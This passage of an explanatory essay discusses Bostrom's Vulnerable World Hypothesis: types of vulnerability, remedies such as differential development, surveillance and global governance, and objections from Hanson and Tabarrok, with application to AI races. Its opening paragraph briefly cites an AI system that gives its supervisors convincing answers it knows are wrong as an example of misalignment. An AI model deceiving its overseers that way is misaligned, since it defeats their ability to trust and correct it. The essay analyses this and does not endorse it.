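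The incentive types also leave out how a system fails. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They contrast such mistakes with misalignment, as when a system gives its supervisors convincing answers that it knows are wrong. Two rival companies, one with each kind of system, might release them early for the same reason. An agreement could make both wait, but their engineers would have very different work to do in the meantime.

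### Remedies for each type

Bostrom considers four general ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing human motives, policing individuals much more effectively, and creating strong global governance. He thinks the first two offer only limited protection. Ending invention everywhere would be unrealistic, and he considers permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe.

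Bostrom supports differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because cheaper enrichment could make bombs easier to build. The same principle could favor developing better decoys for nuclear submarines before better tracking arrives. But this approach can't solve the problem if protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

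Bostrom's other two responses would close what he calls governance gaps, the limits on policing and global governance in the semi-anarchic default condition. The table shows how his responses apply to the types of vulnerability in which people have reason to do harm.

| | One actor's caution | Changing motives | Policing individuals | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Almost no effect | Little effect unless hardly any dangerous people remain | Essential | Needed if some states won't police their citizens |
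| Type-2a | Limited effect | Useful, because there are few actors | Little effect, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b | Almost no effect | Enough only when the temptation is fairly weak | Needed mainly if states can't punish the harm afterwards | Needed if some states won't act |

How much changing people's motives reduces risk depends on the type of vulnerability. Bostrom thinks halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause disaster with a future technology. If that number is equally likely to fall within any of three to six orders of magnitude, halving the group would avert disaster in about 5 to 10 per cent of cases. In the rest, either enough dangerous people would remain or there would have been too few to begin with.

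Under Type-2a, a change of attitude in two or three governments could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that got on as well as Finland and Sweden. Such relations are difficult to build between hostile powers, but diplomats at least know whose attitudes they need to change.

The effect of one actor's caution also depends on the type. In Type-2a, a less careful rival may replace an actor that holds back, while in Type-2b, one person's contribution is too small to matter. Bostrom expects appeals for voluntary caution to be weak in both because the benefit of taking the risk is private, while the whole world shares the danger.

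Bostrom criticizes the argument "if I don't develop it, somebody else will" because a developer usually has some effect on when a technology arrives. If the work made no difference to the timing, it would be a waste of money. Even a month's delay could matter if the technology created a significant risk every month until defences were ready. One company's pause can therefore be worthwhile, but an agreement that others will also wait is worth more.

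Stronger policing is the wrong solution for Type-2a vulnerabilities because the actors with the dangerous incentives are usually governments. Bostrom adds that states' control over their citizens has made some wars worse by helping states collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks the overall effect could just as easily be harmful.

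"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes effective global governance as the solution to a safe first strike. A global authority would prohibit nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them, or would keep its own arsenal in case someone did. A similar authority could regulate an AI race. The US-Chinese talks and the voluntary White House accord of 2026 fall far short of such an authority.

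Type-2b vulnerabilities need less intrusive measures if states can see the damage and punish those responsible later. For harms from AI, Nielsen suggests an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax. He admits that it would be complicated, because the same models can bring large public benefits and some of the harm may be far in the future. Such a tax is better suited to many small, measurable harms than to a race. A company that devastated civilization couldn't pay for the damage afterwards, and one country's tax wouldn't bind a rival state.

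Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend new norms and institutions to deal with the pressures that AI creates, a more modest proposal than Bostrom's general solution. Such measures could include a norm against interfering with other countries' nuclear command systems and common safety standards for AI developers, neither of which would require a world government.

The difference in ambition comes largely from different aims. Bostrom wants protection against dangerous inventions in general, including ones that nobody has thought of, so an institution for each known danger wouldn't be enough for him. But people who already know that AI races are dangerous can design a measure against those races, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. Bostrom himself says it may be prudent to begin with partial solutions in the fields where a dangerous discovery seems most likely.

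### Objections to stronger governance

Bostrom's best-known illustration of better policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings, and officials can send police or a drone if they see something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He calls the device a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name meant to remind readers how a government might use it.

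Bostrom acknowledges many of the dangers of surveillance and world government. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. A world government might be remote and bureaucratic, and would remove some useful competition between states. If a bad ideology took hold or a special interest group captured it, there would be no other country as an example of a different way to live.

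The economist Robin Hanson raised further objections in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about an early version of the paper. Bostrom says little about the disadvantages of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replied that someone who looks for unnoticed benefits should also look for unnoticed disadvantages. He also warned that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme but unlikely scenarios can support more governance or less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other.

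Hanson also doubted that technology is making individuals and small groups steadily more destructive, because he had seen no data showing this. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found that rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. This is a reasonable challenge to claims that Type-1 dangers are already growing, but it has little bearing on Type-2. For decades, a few states have been able to devastate civilization, and small harms from billions of people can add up even if no one becomes more destructive.

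Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and could even increase it. Gradual disempowerment is one reason to take this possibility seriously. An authority that could control every rival, and had AI to watch the population and do its work, would have little need for its citizens' cooperation.

Suppose rivalry between states carries a 1 per cent chance of devastation each year, or about 40 per cent over 50 years. A world government would end the rivalry but have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, or about 22 per cent over the same period. The world government looks safer if the two disasters are equally bad, but rivalry is slightly better if permanent tyranny is twice as bad as devastation. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and people disagree about how to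 compare the outcomes.

Bostrom mainly answers that he hasn't tried to settle the overall question. The vulnerable world hypothesis, if true, is one more reason to strengthen governance, and the more likely the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason. He accepts that other considerations could outweigh it. His argument covers only certain powers, such as the ability to prevent actions that nearly everyone opposes and to solve coordination problems that would otherwise lead to devastation.

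Bostrom doubts that governments can wait until a danger is obvious. During the Cold War, both sides knew that nuclear war was possible, and removing most of the weapons could have saved over $10 trillion, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A new technology might leave much less time. Governments might therefore need to build surveillance systems in advance and leave them mostly unused, which he admits would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

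He suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and by giving officials only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Nielsen is more hesitant and suspects there are other solutions, but he too thinks researchers should explore whether surveillance could come with very strong guarantees of liberty. He finds it encouraging that existing systems have usually had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

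These replies show that a surveillance system could be less dangerous than past ones, but not that it would stay that way, since a government that controlled it might change the safeguards. Under Bostrom's hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could provide the necessary global control, which is the concentration of power that worries his critics.

The distinction between types makes the choice less stark, because the case for watching everyone rests mainly on Type-1, where one undetected person might kill millions. To restrain an AI race, inspectors would need access to a few large developers and their data centres, but not to everybody else's homes. Inspectors could still abuse their access or pass secrets to a rival, but someone can support such inspections without accepting the freedom tag.
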